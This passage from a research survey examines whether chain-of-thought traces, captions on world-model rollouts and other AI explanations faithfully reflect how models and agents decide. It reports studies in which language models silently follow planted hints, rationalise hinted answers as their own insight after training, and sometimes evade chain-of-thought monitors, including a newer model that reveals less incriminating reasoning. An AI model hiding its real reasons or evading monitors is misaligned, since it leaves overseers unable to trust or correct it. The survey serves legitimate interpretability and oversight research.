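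Young put the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times, excluding one kind of hint that only reorders the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate was 79.4 percent for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key and 35.5 percent for hints presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

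These figures depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the traces. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of influential hints in Young's study, almost twice the Anthropic figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A second method searched each trace for keywords and sent only the doubtful cases to a panel of three other language models. For hints from a supposed Stanford professor, this method gave a rate of 97.3 percent, while the Sonnet judge gave 53.9 percent. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, but the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The panel also saw at most 4,000 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens) of a trace. Half of one model's traces were longer than 3,800 tokens, so the panel could easily have missed an acknowledgment.

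Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. Young calls this suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the trace anyway.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful because nobody should expect a network's computation to translate neatly into a step-by-step story. This is a fair defence of traces that leave out minor influences. It is less convincing when the hint changed the model's answer, since a reader who asks why the model chose the new answer needs to know about the hint.

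### Opposite questions, same answer

Because planted hints are artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning about plainly worded questions. The study used 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite correct answers. In one such pair, the first question is whether one film came out later than another, and the second is the same question with the films swapped. Fifteen models answered every question ten times.

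A pair counted as unfaithful if the model got one version right at least 50 percentage points more often than the other, leaned towards Yes or No on questions of that type, and did worse on the version where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. In one trace it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these traces it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible alone, but the two are inconsistent. In other pairs of questions, models gave the same film different release dates, each supporting the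 answer that followed.

The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer models. The rates also aren't comparable with the hint results, because Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, while the hint studies divide only by the answers that a hint changed.

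Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change a model's answer by making it recall different facts. They found evidence for rationalization in the models' activations, which partly encoded the lean towards Yes or No before any reasoning began. They call their measure behavioural and write that passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the internal computation.

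### Reasoning the model cannot do without

The main argument in favour of traces is that a language model has only a fixed amount of computation for each token, called a forward pass. If a problem takes more steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write intermediate results into its trace and read them back. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes a chain of thought that rationalizes an answer from one that computes it. A model can use the hint "the answer is B" without mentioning it, but if the hint encodes B in a long calculation, the model may have to do the calculation in its trace, where a monitor can see it.

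Emmons and colleagues tested this only on Google's Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. With simple hints, models followed the hint without mentioning it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they would have picked that option anyway. With complex hints, this excess fell to near zero for most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though it had received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints too, but it almost always mentioned them.

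The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the drop. A model may be unable to decode a complex hint silently, or it may be less likely to use a hint once it has decoded it in writing. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out their decoding of hints they could have decoded silently. Some of the openness therefore seems to be a habit, and the researchers warn that training against a monitor could remove it.

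METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR took maths problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts and gave it a clue to the answer. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought. Only three of these runs had a chain of thought that plausibly neither showed the reasoning nor mentioned the clue.

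This standard is looser than the one in the hint studies. A trace passes if it shows every major step from the clue to the answer, even if it falsely attributes the numbers to a dream. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues, which they otherwise usually ignored.

METR then gave another language model the problem, the trace and the output, but not the clue. This second model recognized 99.3 percent of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that hadn't. It did about as well on clues that models could use without writing out their reasoning, even though the traces often didn't mention those clues. So a trace can be unfaithful and still reveal what the model is doing. But if only one run in a hundred used a clue, roughly four out of five flagged runs would not have used one.

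*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may need its reasoning trace without relying on it exclusively or writing down everything relevant. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points to experiments in which models improved on some tasks by producing meaningless tokens, such as rows of dots. A trace might similarly help by letting the network do more computation, whatever its words mean. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used a model's activations from before it wrote any of its trace to predict whether it would use a hint, and predicted this as well as a monitor that read the whole trace.

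The newest frontier models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra includes less incriminating information in its chain of thought than its predecessor did, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

### Driving policies that write out their reasons

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that receives images and instructions and outputs movements. Some write a reasoning trace first, which makes them a useful link between language models and the agents that fitted world models are used to explain. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that plan a car's path.

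Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of a driving model called Alpamayo. The first had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the second had received further training with reinforcement learning. For 200 driving situations, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also measured which version's planned path was closer to an expert's. The second version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was no better, or was worse. Some of the improvement in driving may therefore not have come through the written reasoning. The evidence is thin because 200 cases divided among several categories leave few in each, and the researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

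Their definition of faithfulness is more useful. They divide a trace into a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a manoeuvre $z_3$, such as "turn right". The policy then outputs the path $a$. A faithful policy has to pass the following test for an observation $o$, any step $k$ and any replacement text $z'$, with $K = 3$ steps in all:

$$\pi(a \mid o, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, do(z_k = z')) = \sum_{z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K} \pi(z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K \mid z')\,\pi(a \mid z_K)$$

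When someone overwrites step $k$ of the chain of thought, the policy writes the remaining steps from the new text, and its path depends only on the last step. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the image suggests going straight.

Taken literally, the equation is too strict for driving. The words "turn right" don't describe how sharply the road bends, so a policy needs to use the image again to plan a usable path, which the equation doesn't allow. A more realistic version would let the image influence how the car carries out a manoeuvre but not which manoeuvre it chooses.

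Because such interventions are impractical during training, Foutter and colleagues instead check whether five pairs of items fit together, such as the scene and its description, or the justification and the path. A trace is consistent only if all five pairs pass. They prove that a faithful policy always produces consistent traces, assuming a perfect judge of consistency, but that an unfaithful policy can produce them too. For example, a policy could plan its path directly from the image and separately write a trace that happens to match.

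The first half holds only if we also assume that the policy uses words with their normal meaning. If a policy always turns left after writing "turn right", the text controls the path, so the policy can satisfy the equation. But any reader would call the trace inconsistent, because the text misreports the action.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, named Pinocchio, to detect inconsistent pairs, and rewarded a driving policy both for satisfying the critic and for planning accurate paths. On about 20,000 new driving situations in Germany, 61.4 percent of this policy's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 57.5 percent for a policy rewarded for matching expert reasoning and 43.4 percent for one rewarded only for its path. The critic-trained policy's average path error was about 4 percent higher than that of the policy rewarded only for its path.

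Gemini, the language model that scored these outputs, had also labelled the critic's training data, so the policy may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of pairs, depending on the check.

In a last test, the researchers inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The trained policy's reasoning and path both responded correctly in 7.6 percent of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 percent (about three) for a newer version of Alpamayo. The paper describes this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene, the policy rewarded only for its path produced reasoning that called for slowing down, followed by a plan to speed up.

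### Replacing the text and replacing the rollout

Overwriting part of an explanation shows how a chain of thought differs from a fitted model's rollout. Suppose a language model controls the agent in the seven-cell corridor and writes "The coin is on the right, so I will step right" before it moves. Researchers can change "right" to "left" and see which way the agent steps. If it steps left, the text influenced the action.

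One can also replace a fitted model's rollout $\tau$ with a different one $\tau'$, for example one in which the agent goes left and finds the coin at cell 1. But the policy doesn't receive the rollout as an input, so for every possible replacement

$$p(a \mid do(\tau = \tau'), s) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

The agent still steps right under all three of the corridor's policies. Even policy C, which searches for a route, searches its own internal map and not the fitted model. The test therefore can't show whether a policy plans. Some robot policies generate a predicted future while choosing an action, and intervening on that prediction can be informative.

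*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the decision depends on the explanation, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation correctly reflects how the model made the decision. A fitted model's rollout can never have causal faithfulness, though it could have explanatory faithfulness, as it does for policy C but not for policy B.

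### Explanations requested after the answer

An explanation requested after a language model has answered is a closer parallel to a rollout, because it can't have influenced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats free-text rationales and chains of thought as different forms of explanation, and describes a chain of thought as reasoning that a model writes before its prediction.

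Cheah and colleagues describe the decision $Y$ and the explanation $Z$ as

$$Y = f_\theta(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g_\theta(X, Y, U_Z)$$

where $X$ is the prompt and the two $U$ terms stand for hidden influences such as the model's biases. The explanation takes the finished decision as an input, much as a rollout starts from the action that the policy has chosen. But $\theta$, the network's weights, occurs in both functions. The network that explains the decision is the one that made it. A fitted model has separate weights, and its training data record only what the policy did.

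To measure explanatory faithfulness, Cheah and colleagues insert a word into a prompt and check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. In their example, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model chooses "to be helpful" as the reason. Suppose it switches to "to take credit" when "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late". A faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy. The score is the correlation between changed decisions and mentions across many prompts, so a model can't score well by mentioning every inserted word or none.

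Two models with about eight billion parameters each scored near zero before reinforcement learning that rewarded them for mentioning only the words that mattered. After training, the best score on familiar tasks was 0.664. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to predict which insertions would change their decisions. The models learned this about equally well, but still often failed to mention those insertions when asked to explain their decisions.

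A fitted world model has no comparable information, so its rollout stays the same if retraining changes a policy's reasons but not its actions along the path. A language model's later explanation could change after such retraining, because the retrained weights also generate the explanation, though it might stay the same. Some researchers train a self-model together with an agent to create a similar connection.

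### What training rewards

Language models first learn to imitate human text, which contains many reasons people gave for their decisions, some made up afterwards. Developers then often reward correct answers, and a chain of thought can help a model get the right answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Developers may also train on human preferences, which can favour responses that sound good.

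Dhoot and colleagues observed such a change in public checkpoints of OLMo-3, a fully open language model. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint pointed elsewhere, and wrote openly that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that argument as its own insight. The result covers only one model, one set of questions and simple hints, but it shows that further training can make a model less open about its reasons even as it becomes harder to mislead.

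A fitted world model learns only to predict the environment, so its training doesn't reward persuading people or concealing a bias. Any persuasive wording comes from the caption. If developers use a language model instead of a template to write the caption, it will reflect the way that language model tends to explain things.

The prediction can still fit an action suspiciously well. In the earlier radar example, the fitted model may predict an obstacle if the car brakes and a clear road if it drives on. This resembles the film example, where the stated release date changed with the answer, but here missing data causes the problem rather than a learned habit of justifying answers.

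### Which findings carry over

The rates measured for chain-of-thought don't transfer to fitted world models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25 percent of the hints that influenced its answers, but that figure depends on the model, the hints and the method of judging, and it doesn't measure how often captions on rollouts are wrong. The evidence that language models can evade a monitor doesn't transfer either, because a fitted world model doesn't choose what to reveal.

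Emmons and colleagues and METR argue that a model that needs written reasoning to reach an answer has to leave that reasoning where others can read it. This reassurance doesn't apply to a world model fitted after training, because the model-free policy doesn't need the fitted model for anything. Even if the policy's task is very hard and its internal computation very long, none of that computation has to appear in the fitted model's rollout.

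The proof about consistency applies more strongly to world models fitted after training. A driving policy needs some training before its text matches its path, but a rollout matches the action automatically because its first step is the action the policy chose. If a matching trace can't establish that a policy used its written reasons, a match between an action and its rollout is no evidence that the policy used the rollout.

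The hint studies' method can also be used here, since it only requires changing the input and querying the policy again. Researchers can alter one feature of the state, see whether the action changes and check whether the explanation mentions that feature. They would need to interpret an omission differently for rollouts, because a language model could have written about the hint, while a caption can only use the concepts its designers supplied. If the score display influences an Atari agent but "score" isn't among those concepts, no caption will mention it.

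METR's distinction between faithful and informative traces is also useful for rollouts, but rollouts provide different information. A trace can contain part of the working that led to an answer, so a monitor may detect a borrowed answer even when the trace doesn't mention the borrowing. A rollout shows only where the policy's actions lead. An operator could use one to see that a robot is about to hit a wall, but on the original CoinRun levels, a monitor could not tell from rollouts that the agent was ignoring the coin.

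## Tests of whether a predicted future played a part in the decision

On the original CoinRun levels, an agent that heads for the coin and one that just runs right can produce the same rollouts. Researchers have to experiment on the policy to tell them apart. Some experiments only require changing the policy's inputs, while others also require access to its activations.

### Explaining two policies that behave alike

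Researchers can apply an explanation method to two policies that choose the same actions for different reasons, then test whether a judge who reads an explanation can tell which policy it came from. A judge who guesses will be right half the time on average, and will get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2 percent of the time.

We can work out the result for a fitted world model in advance. In the corridor with the coin at cell 7, policy A, which steps towards the coin, and policy B, which always steps right, produce the same records. Their fitted models, rollouts and captions therefore also match, so the judge can only guess.

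A method that is allowed to query the policy in any state could distinguish A from B by moving the coin. But it still couldn't distinguish policy C, which searches for a route, from a table that copies all of C's answers.

Researchers can make such pairs by training agents differently, as with the Atari agents that had useful or random hint pixels. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three agents with different rewards in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The paper shows two of these agents taking the same action in the same state and receiving different explanations. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the explanations differ.

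Another option is to build a model that can't depend on a particular feature. Kim and colleagues took classifiers for diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, removed the most important feature from each (blood glucose, for instance), and retrained them. They then scored explanations by whether a reader could use them to predict how the classifier would respond to changes, where chance is 0.5. A language model that wrote explanations without examining the classifier scored 0.74 on the original classifiers. On the retrained ones it scored 0.60 according to the results table, or 0.68 according to the text. A system that queried the classifiers scored 0.70 on the originals and 0.71 on the retrained ones. The same test could work for agents. If a CoinRun policy has never been able to see the coin, any explanation that says it jumps to get the coin is wrong.

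If a method passes, its explanations contain some information about how the two policies differ, but it might still describe both wrongly, in different ways. Researchers also have to confirm that the policies decide differently, because different rewards or training data don't guarantee that they do.

The weight-randomization check that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps is weaker here, because it changes the policy's behaviour as well as the basis for its decisions. Suppose random weights make policy B step left or right with equal probability. Its first three steps then lead straight to cell 7 one time in eight, instead of every time. The explanation method passes the check because the rollout has changed, even though it would still give the same explanation for the original A and B.

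### Editing the state and querying the policy

A more direct way to test a caption is to change something it mentions and see whether the policy's action changes. Kim and colleagues built a system that does this. A language model drafts an explanation of an agent's action, using standard tools such as feature-importance scores, then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones with up to three queries each. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. It deletes or rewrites claims that fail, and omits or hedges those it can't settle.

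The paper calls a tool "inherently faithful" if running the policy directly settles whether the tool's output is true. One output that meets this standard is "With the iron removed, the policy still makes the pickaxe." A fitted model's prediction that "the agent will reach the coin in three steps" does not, because its truth also depends on whether the model is right.

To measure how much the tests helped, Kim and colleagues had an evaluator, also a language model, read each explanation and write five predictions about what the policy would do after specific changes to the state. They then ran the policy to check the predictions. Over 41 questions about the three Crafter agents, explanations from the full system scored 0.46. Without the tests, the same system scored 0.17, and asking the language model to reflect on its draft instead raised this only to 0.18. Ratings of how good the explanations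 sounded didn't reflect this difference. Informativeness was rated 0.90 with and without the tests, and fluency was rated slightly higher without them.

The paper lists several limits. Each explanation gets its own set of predictions, so one that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests. No people took part, and all the language models came from one family. The comparison also lacks a control in which the untested system gets the same number of extra queries but doesn't aim them at particular claims. An edit can produce an impossible state or change several things at once, and even a valid edit shows only what the policy does in the edited state.

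"Inherently faithful" also covers only what the policy does after the edit, but the explanation usually includes a claim about why the policy acted as it did. The car brakes if either its camera or its radar detects an obstacle. When both detect one, removing the radar signal alone changes nothing, and by the system's rules this refutes the claim that the radar mattered. Removing both signals would show that the car does respond to them.

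Ten of the 41 questions asked about the agent's plan, for example "What is the model's future plan?" The tests raised the score on these from 0.15 to 0.48. But the three agents were trained with a form of deep Q-learning, and nothing in their design computes a plan. A reader who correctly predicts an agent's next action in an edited state has learned something about its behaviour, whether or not the agent has a plan.

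Pairs of edits can come closer to testing whether a predicted future played a part in a decision. Suppose an agent stands at a fork, with a short upper route and a longer lower route to a coin, and the caption reads, "I am going up because that leads to the coin." Researchers make one version of the level with a block on the upper route, several steps away, and another with the same block just beside the route. Both edits change the picture by about the same amount, but only the first changes where going up leads. If the policy switches to the lower route only in the first version, its action depends on whether the upper route is open. This wouldn't show that the policy simulated the route, because a reactive policy could have learned to recognize blocked routes from many similar levels. If the policy goes up in both versions, that is evidence against the caption's explanation.

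### Guaranteeing the outcome

Captions often state a purpose, such as getting the coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of intention that makes such statements testable. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

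Formally, let $U$ be the agent's utilities, $\pi$ its policy and $\hat\pi$ an alternative. Leaving out a refinement for random events, the agent intends the outcomes $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum U_{Y_\pi}\right]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this. The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if $Y$ were fixed at the values that its own policy would have produced.

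Suppose the coin in the corridor is worth 1 and steps carry no penalty. From cell 4, always stepping right earns 1 and always stepping left earns 0. If the game guaranteed the coin either way, stepping left would also earn 1, so the inequality holds and the agent counts as intending to get the coin. But this calculation uses the game's rewards and rules, so the result is the same for policies A, B and C. The definition requires the agent's own utilities and beliefs. Policy C has a goal and a map that could serve as these, while policy B has neither.

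Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which researchers fix the outcome and check whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and keeps its usual policy only when that policy is strictly better.

To try this in the corridor, suppose the policies can handle a second coin, and A steps towards the nearer one. With coins at cells 1 and 7, both directions lead to a coin in three steps, so C may well keep stepping right. The proof's last condition excludes this kind of tie. Moving the extra coin to cell 2 makes left strictly better, which goes a little beyond a guarantee but gives a clear result. A and C now step left, but B still steps right, so the claim that B steps right to get the coin fails.

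The guarantee also has to be visible to the agent. If the game secretly gave the coin's reward whatever happened, none of the three policies would change course, because their inputs contain only positions. Retraining them under the guarantee would test what the training process responds to rather than what the finished policy aims at.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to earlier CoinRun results. The agent trained with coins at the end of the level still runs to the end when the coin is directly in front of it, so it doesn't count as intending to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end when the coin is in front of it, so it does count. A complete check would have to consider every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible, so they conclude only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own for the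 first agent's behaviour. This is compatible with Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin may have influenced the agent weakly.

The definition could remove much of the irrelevant detail from rollouts, which include everything that happens along the way. In the Sokoban experiment with a blue floor tile, an accurate rollout could show the agent stepping on the tile. But the agent would presumably take the same route even if it were going to touch the tile whatever it did, so stepping on the tile is a side effect rather than a purpose.

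An intervention may also change more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused, perhaps because the added sentence made it clear what the text was about. A naive reading of the definition would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it changed its behaviour once the user had the knowledge.

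A pass is good evidence that the outcome matters to the agent's choice. It doesn't show that the agent predicted the outcome, since policy A passes without computing any future states.

### Reading and rewriting a plan inside the network

Researchers have to examine a policy's activations to tell whether it computes a future. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this for a DRC agent, the type of recurrent Sokoban player that Chung and colleagues had classed as an implicit planner. The agent has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight board.

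The researchers guessed that a plan might consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these values from the 32 numbers at a square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. The decoded directions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

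A probe can find information that the policy never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's activations. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To write a value into a square, they added the probe's vector for that value to the square's activations. They wrote "never" into squares along the short route and wrote the direction leading onto the long route at its start. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had to walk to the boxes and 200 in which it had to push a box. They then repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

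| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points over five sets of vectors. Some random vectors evidently diverted the agent quite often, so the baseline is rough. But the probe vectors did much better than the random ones in most cases, and the agent had to find most of the long route itself.

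Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. The interventions are strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is mainly examples in which the decoded plan first follows an impossible route and then switches to a possible one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, its decoded plans became better predictions of what it later did. During training, the agent became able to benefit from such waiting at about the same time as its plans became decodable.

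Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar network in more detail and found that they could read its plans without probes. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels, in which a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for a random 37 of the path channels. Changing the channels for box and agent movement made the agent take a different action in 88.1 percent of cases.

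They also found weights that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and found that negative values at obstacles cut off routes that can't work. These weights encode how each move changes position, so they form part of a transition model. Richens and colleagues had proved that a sufficiently general agent's policy must encode a world model, but not that the agent uses it. There is good evidence that part of such a model helps this network choose its moves.

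Researchers could compare a fitted model's rollout with the plan decoded from the real policy's activations at the current step. They would run the policy inside the fitted model from the current state and label each square with the direction in which the rollout next pushes a box off it, or with "never". They would then decode the same labels from the activations. Simple accuracy would be misleading because most squares are "never". If a rollout pushes boxes off only five of the 64 squares, a plan that labels every square "never" agrees with it on 92 percent of the board. Bush and colleagues avoid this problem with the macro F1 score, which weights the five labels equally and would give that plan only about 0.19.

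Even a high score in ordinary play would be weak evidence. The probe learns to predict what the agent will later do, and the rollout predicts the same thing, so the two should agree if both work well. Cases in which the agent changes its plan would be more informative. Suppose the decoded plan sends a box to the upper target, but two moves later the agent switches to the lower one. An accurate rollout would show the lower target from the start, even though the agent was planning to use the upper one when it made the first move.

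Researchers could then test the caption itself. If the caption is "the agent is moving left to push a box to the lower target," they could write "never" along that box's path and see whether the agent still moves left. If it does, that part of the predicted future probably didn't determine the move. No one seems to have run this comparison on a fitted model's rollouts, though the components needed for it already exist.

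Failing to find a plan would be weaker evidence than finding one, because a policy may store its plan in a form that linear probes can't read, or in terms that the researchers didn't think of. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a network without recurrence. This makes it less safe to assume that an agent doesn't plan just because it is model-free, as Chung and colleagues did for IMPALA. The detailed work so far concerns small networks in a puzzle where a plan maps easily onto the board, so finding a plan in a driving policy would be much harder.

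### Changing the predicted future

The most obvious test is to change the predicted future and see whether the action changes. With a world model fitted after training, the action never changes, because the policy doesn't receive the prediction. World action models, by contrast, are robot policies that generate the future themselves. Experiments show that an agent can generate a future, or store information about one, and still make little use of it.

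In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of connecting the predicted video to the actions. In some of them, the part that generates actions can't read the video. In two designs where it can, the researchers damaged the generated future while the robot was choosing its actions, either by mixing the future frames with noise, at strengths of up to 0.5, or by swapping the order of the two future frames.

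Even at its strongest, noise changed the predicted actions by less than 1 percent and made no substantial difference to how often the robot succeeded. Reversing time changed the actions by about 2.3 percent on a set of familiar tabletop tasks and lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies conditions such as camera angles, lighting and object positions, it changed the actions by 13 to 14 percent and lowered the success rate by 24 to 32 points.

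Tang and colleagues conclude that the generated future influences actions mainly through its order in time and much less through its exact content. The result on order needs some caution because the policies were presumably never trained on reversed futures, so part of the drop in performance may come from unfamiliar input rather than from losing information they normally use. The test of content may also be weak, since noise at half strength may leave the broad outlines of a scene intact. Still, someone who watches the generated video to learn why the robot acted will look mostly at its content, such as which cup the hand is reaching for, and the policy performed surprisingly well when that content was damaged.

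Another approach is to remove the generated future. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to predict both video and actions, but skipped the video prediction when running the robot. The policy succeeded 91.8 percent of the time on RoboTwin, a benchmark of more than 50 two-armed tasks. Two otherwise similar versions that generated a future at run time scored 90.6 and 91.3 percent, while a version never trained on video prediction scored 83.8 percent. Training on video prediction therefore helped on these tasks, but generating video at run time did not. Because the policies were trained separately, the comparison shows that a very similar policy can manage without a generated future, but it doesn't prove that the versions with one ignored it.

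Fast-WAM could still be using predictions stored in its activations, without turning them into video. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*. Their linear probes found a good deal of information in Fast-WAM's deeper layers about how the scene will change. They then erased this information from the features that the action-generating part reads, except for what could be inferred from the action and the robot's current position. Robot policies of this type generate actions starting from random noise, so the action varies slightly from run to run even in the same situation. The erasure shifted the action less than this variation did, and about as much as erasing the same number of random directions.

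This result shows that decoding the future with a probe is not enough to conclude that the robot was acting on it. The erasure removes only information that a linear probe can find, so the policy might still use other information about the future. But the same procedure did have a large effect on RelayWAM, a modified design with extra layers that pass predictive information to the part that generates actions. Wang and colleagues report that training on future prediction raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 15.6 points with these layers and by 5.2 points without them.

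Evidence also suggests that some policies need a representation of the future at run time. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared matched policies with and without one. On familiar tasks, the policies with it succeeded 97.75 percent of the time and those without it 96.85 percent, which fits the Fast-WAM result. On LIBERO-Plus, however, the rates were 67.72 percent with it and 53.75 percent without. The gap was much larger on new tasks for which the policies had seen videos but no recorded actions, where the rates were 69.90 and 5.90 percent.

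The researchers then reduced how much of the future the better version generated. Such a policy normally starts with pure noise in place of the future frames and removes the noise over ten passes. They froze what the action-generating part could read after one pass, with the input still pure noise. On one group of tasks, tested in four conditions, the policy still beat the version without a future by 8 to 90 points. The other nine passes, which turn the noise into a clear picture, added at most 1.8 points.

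Even with pure noise as input, the policy may form a rough internal prediction on its first pass, because training teaches the network to estimate the difference between the noise and the true future. A video shown to an operator would come from all ten passes, but the policy acts about as well without the last nine. The clear picture is therefore a poor guide to what the action depended on, even though the action did depend on something computed in the place where the future would go.

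It also matters whether the agent imagines the future before or after it predicts its actions. *GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy that first imagines a single frame about three seconds ahead, then uses it to guide several short sequences of actions. The policy succeeded in 72.2 percent of attempts at a set of kitchen tasks, compared with 64.4 percent for a version without run-time imagination. The paper contrasts this design with LaWAM, which generates its imagined subgoal from actions it has already predicted. Changing that subgoal can't change the actions that produced it, so it has the same limitation as a fitted model's rollout, even though the agent generates it itself.

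## Training the explanation together with the agent

Researchers who train a policy themselves can train an explanatory model with it, while anyone who receives a finished policy can only test it. Training the two together gives the explanation a real connection to the agent, but that connection may support one claim about the agent without supporting others. For example, the caption "I am stepping right because that leads to the coin" can mean that the agent will reach the coin, that it expects to, that it aims to, or that this is what made it step right.

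*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) proposes giving an agent a "model of self" that exists only for explanation and may only approximate how the agent decides. On its own, this model would have the same weakness as a fitted world model, because the agent could act without it.

### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues add a second table to Q-learning. The usual table stores one number for each state and action, the expected return. The belief map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ stores a whole grid of numbers for each, which count how often the agent expects to pass through every state-action pair afterwards, with later visits discounted. After each step, the algorithm updates the map in the same way as the values:

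$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

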